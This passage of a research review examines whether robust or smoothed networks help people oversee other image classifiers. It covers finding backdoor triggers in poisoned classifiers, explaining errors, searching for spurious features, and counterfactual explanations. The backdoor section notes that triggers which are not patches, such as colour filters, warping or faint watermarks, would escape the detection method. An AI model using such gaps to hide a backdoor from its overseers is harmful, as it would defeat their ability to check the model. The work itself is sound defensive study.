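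The first two groups had the same tool and could test their patches on the classifier, so the 21-point gap between them comes from a fair comparison. The third group had no way to test a patch, which may partly explain its poor result. With five people in each group, one or two skilled participants could have widened the gap considerably. Even so, unlike the others, this experiment has known faults, a count of how many of them people found, and a version without robustness.

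The robustness here came from smoothing, not adversarial training. When Sun and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier without a denoiser, they saw no obvious pattern. Part of the clarity therefore comes from the denoiser, which had learned to restore natural images and had never encountered the backdoor. This does little harm, because the participants did not have to trust the picture; they used it to guess a trigger, then tested the guess on the suspect classifier. On poisoned classifiers, the first group's triggers succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 80% for the second group's and 8% for patches cut out at random. On clean classifiers, the first group's triggers changed the answer only 6% of the time.

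The method reveals that a backdoor exists, but not necessarily what the attacker's trigger looks like. On ImageNet, some of the triggers that Sun and colleagues constructed looked nothing like the original and worked better. In one two-class classifier, their trigger succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the original. An overseer who blocked only the trigger found this way might leave others working. The method also covers only triggers that are patches, so it would miss a colour filter, a slight warping of the image or a faint watermark.

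### Examining a standard model with a robust helper

The smoothed classifier in that study still contains the suspect classifier, but Singla and colleagues used features from one network to describe the failures of a separate network. They ran ImageNet photographs through a robust ResNet-50, recorded its features, and trained decision trees on those features to predict which photographs a standard ResNet-50 would misclassify.

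For example, the standard network misclassified 30.9% of the photographs labelled "purse". One feature of the robust network appears to respond to buckles. On photographs where that feature was weak, the standard network's error rate was 41.8%, and these photographs accounted for 64% of its errors. Together, these figures imply an error rate of about 21% where the feature was strong.

These error rates describe the standard network, regardless of which network supplied the features. It is less certain that the errors occur because the standard network relies on buckles. Purses without a visible buckle may also be half hidden or photographed from behind more often, which could explain the errors instead. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, and that the features may be attributes of the data that the standard network doesn't represent. A direct test would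 be to erase the buckle from photographs of purses and see whether the standard network's answers change.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right that standard networks use predictive patterns that people can't see, a robust helper can't identify those patterns because it was trained to ignore them. Failures that the patterns cause will either go unexplained or be attributed to a visible feature that happens to accompany them.

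Singla and colleagues compared explanations of the two networks automatically. For each class, they checked whether the most important group of images in the tree had an error rate more than 10 points above the class average and contained more than a fifth of the errors. When they grouped images by true label and used a single split, 97.7% of classes met both conditions for the robust network and 59.6% for the standard one. With trees three levels deep, the figures were 89.9% and 90.0%. When they grouped images by predicted label, the robust network did better at both depths.

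The comparison unfairly favours the robust network, so it supports the optimists less than it first appears to. The robust network's failures were described using its own features, while the standard network's were described using another network's. A fair control would explain the standard network's failures using its own features. The robust network also generally makes more errors, which leaves more room for some groups of images to have a much higher error rate than others.

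### Searching ImageNet for spurious features

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used a robust helper on a larger scale to look for harmful spurious features, meaning those that can trigger a class even when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful spurious feature if a network classifies an image of a feeder with no bird as "hummingbird".

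They first split the score of each class k in a robust ResNet-50 into a constant and a sum of components:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

The components come from a principal component analysis of the class's training images, so each describes one way those images differ. For hummingbirds, one component is large when the photograph shows a feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues then started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase a component as much as possible within an l2 budget of 30, a step that requires a robust network. If the result looked like a feeder, contained no hummingbird and still received a high probability of "hummingbird", the feature was probably harmful.

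A machine-learning researcher looked at ten components for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using photographs, heat maps and generated pictures. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. Nobody repeated the search without the generated pictures, so we don't know how many features a person would have found from the photographs and heat maps alone. Neuhaus and colleagues think that the components and photographs are in principle sufficient for the search, and that the generated pictures mainly help to judge how harmful a feature is.

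They also checked the findings on standard networks, using real photographs. For each of 100 features, they collected 75 photographs that show the feature but not the object. They measured how often a classifier gives a genuine photograph of the class a higher probability than one of these. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the two kinds of photograph apart would score 0.5. The table also shows the scores after a repair.

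| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used for the search | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Another robust ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |

The last three classifiers are standard networks that were not used to choose the photographs, and all three fall well below 1. So the helper found faults that standard networks share, probably because the networks learned them from the same training images. In this case, the explanation fits the other models at least roughly.

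The robust networks have the worst scores, which fits the evidence that they can rely more on backgrounds. But some of the photographs were selected because the first robust network ranked them highly for the feature, and this accounts for part of its low score. The second robust network wasn't used to select photographs and scored almost as badly. Its low accuracy could be the reason, but the comparison includes no equally inaccurate standard network to test this.

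The repair requires no retraining. It removes whatever a spurious component adds to the class score, but leaves any amount that it subtracts:

$$f_k^{\text{repaired}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

Here S_k is the set of components that people marked as spurious. Suppose a photograph of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and 7 for "bee", and the feeder component supplies 4 of the 9. After the repair, "hummingbird" scores 5, so the network predicts "bee". To repair a different network, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the helper's component across the class's training images. They then remove that direction's positive contribution in the same way.

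The repair eliminated 36% of the first robust network's shortfall from a perfect score, compared with 21% of VOLO-D5's, 8% of ConvNeXt-L's and 6% of ViT-B's. The helper can therefore identify faults in standard networks more reliably than it can locate them. The repair is still worth having because it barely reduced the standard networks' accuracy.

### When the clarity comes from the helper

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* uses robust networks only as helpers. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an image that the classifier assigns to a different class, and it is meant to show what would have to change for the answer to change. For a standard classifier, the smallest such alteration is usually an adversarial example, which tells a person nothing. The method therefore builds a gradual path of images from the original to one in the new class,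 and minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\big\|^2\;+\;\lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(z_T)),\,y'\big)$$

An image generator g turns each code zᵢ into an image, and h_k is the activation of layer k in a robust network. The first term keeps these activations similar between successive images, where w_k weights the layers and δt is the step along the path. The standard classifier f, the model to be explained, appears only in the second term, which requires f to assign the last image to the new class y′.

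The path also initially leads to a real image of the new class. The method then repeatedly shortens it, keeping an endpoint that the classifier still assigns to that class. So the generator makes the images realistic, the robust network keeps the steps smooth, and the classifier mostly determines where the path stops.

Suppose two standard classifiers separate smiling faces from serious ones, the first by the mouth and the second by the eyes. The path from a serious face to a smiling one changes both the mouth and the eyes. If the first classifier switches its answer halfway along the path and the second slightly later, the two explanations will be almost the same picture of a smiling face. Each is correct in a narrow sense, because the classifier does give the new answer for that image. But an overseer couldn't tell from these pictures which feature each classifier used, and might well assume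 that both look at the whole face.

The robust network may also contribute less than the design suggests. A change it doesn't respond to adds nothing to the first term, so the first term alone can't rule out an invisible change that fools the standard classifier. The generator and the real image at the end of the initial path probably keep the result recognisable.

To find out whether such an explanation fits the original model, researchers have to test that model. They could change only the mouth and check the classifier's answer, or swap in a classifier with a known different rule and see whether the pictures change. Wong and colleagues did something similar with a language model that detects toxic comments. They noticed that a copy with a sparse final layer counted words for religious and other groups as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences made the copy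 classify 74.4% of them as harmless, and the original model 62.2%. The original model therefore had the fault too, though the copy exaggerated it somewhat, and they found it without adversarial training.

### The costs to an overseer

Replacing a standard model with a robust one lowers accuracy, by nearly 13 points for the ResNet-50s of Wong and colleagues. The sparse robust network that people could predict was even less accurate, at 57.7%. Giving the standard network a sparse final layer lowers its accuracy by less than two points, so an overseer who wants a more predictable model could reasonably try that first.

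The loss of accuracy depends on the data. Han and colleagues saw a clear loss on their small MRI and CT datasets and a smaller one on 191,027 chest X-rays. With dual batch norm, they found no significant loss on any of the three. But on X-rays from another source, the dual model was slightly worse than the standard one at detecting several conditions, including an enlarged heart. The dual model also has two modes, one for each set of rescaling layers, and good accuracy in the mode for ordinary scans doesn't show that the model resists attacks in that mode.

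The extra computation for adversarial training matters less when the robust network only helps to investigate other models, because one network can be reused in many investigations. Neuhaus and colleagues used theirs to repair a wide range of classifiers without retraining them. Smoothing avoids adversarial training but requires more computation for each image. Sun and colleagues took 100 attack steps with 16 noisy copies at each, or 1,600 gradient computations per image.

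Adversarial training also protects only against the perturbations it covers. The images that Reznik and colleagues used were not small alterations of photographs, so the training objective did not directly constrain how the models classified them. Nor does the training cover backdoor triggers such as brightly coloured patches, which far exceed the usual limits on perturbation size. For one type of backdoor on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues managed to poison ResNets only by starting from adversarially trained ones. The finished classifiers may no longer have been robust, but starting from a robust model evidently didn't keep the backdoor out.

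Overconfidence is the hardest drawback to measure. In the student survey by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training raised trust with almost no gain in faithfulness. More faithful explanations would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed, and then had to predict its answers on new texts. They did only slightly better than guessing, and seeing explanations didn't help, even for linear models, whose weights describe the decision rule exactly.

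None of these studies measured whether clear explanations from a robust model lead people to accept more of its wrong answers. Wong and colleagues found that people often judged the feature behind an error to be a better match than the correct one, so this is a real possibility. An experiment could show people right and wrong answers from a robust and a standard model of equal accuracy, with and without explanations, and count how many wrong answers they accept in each case.
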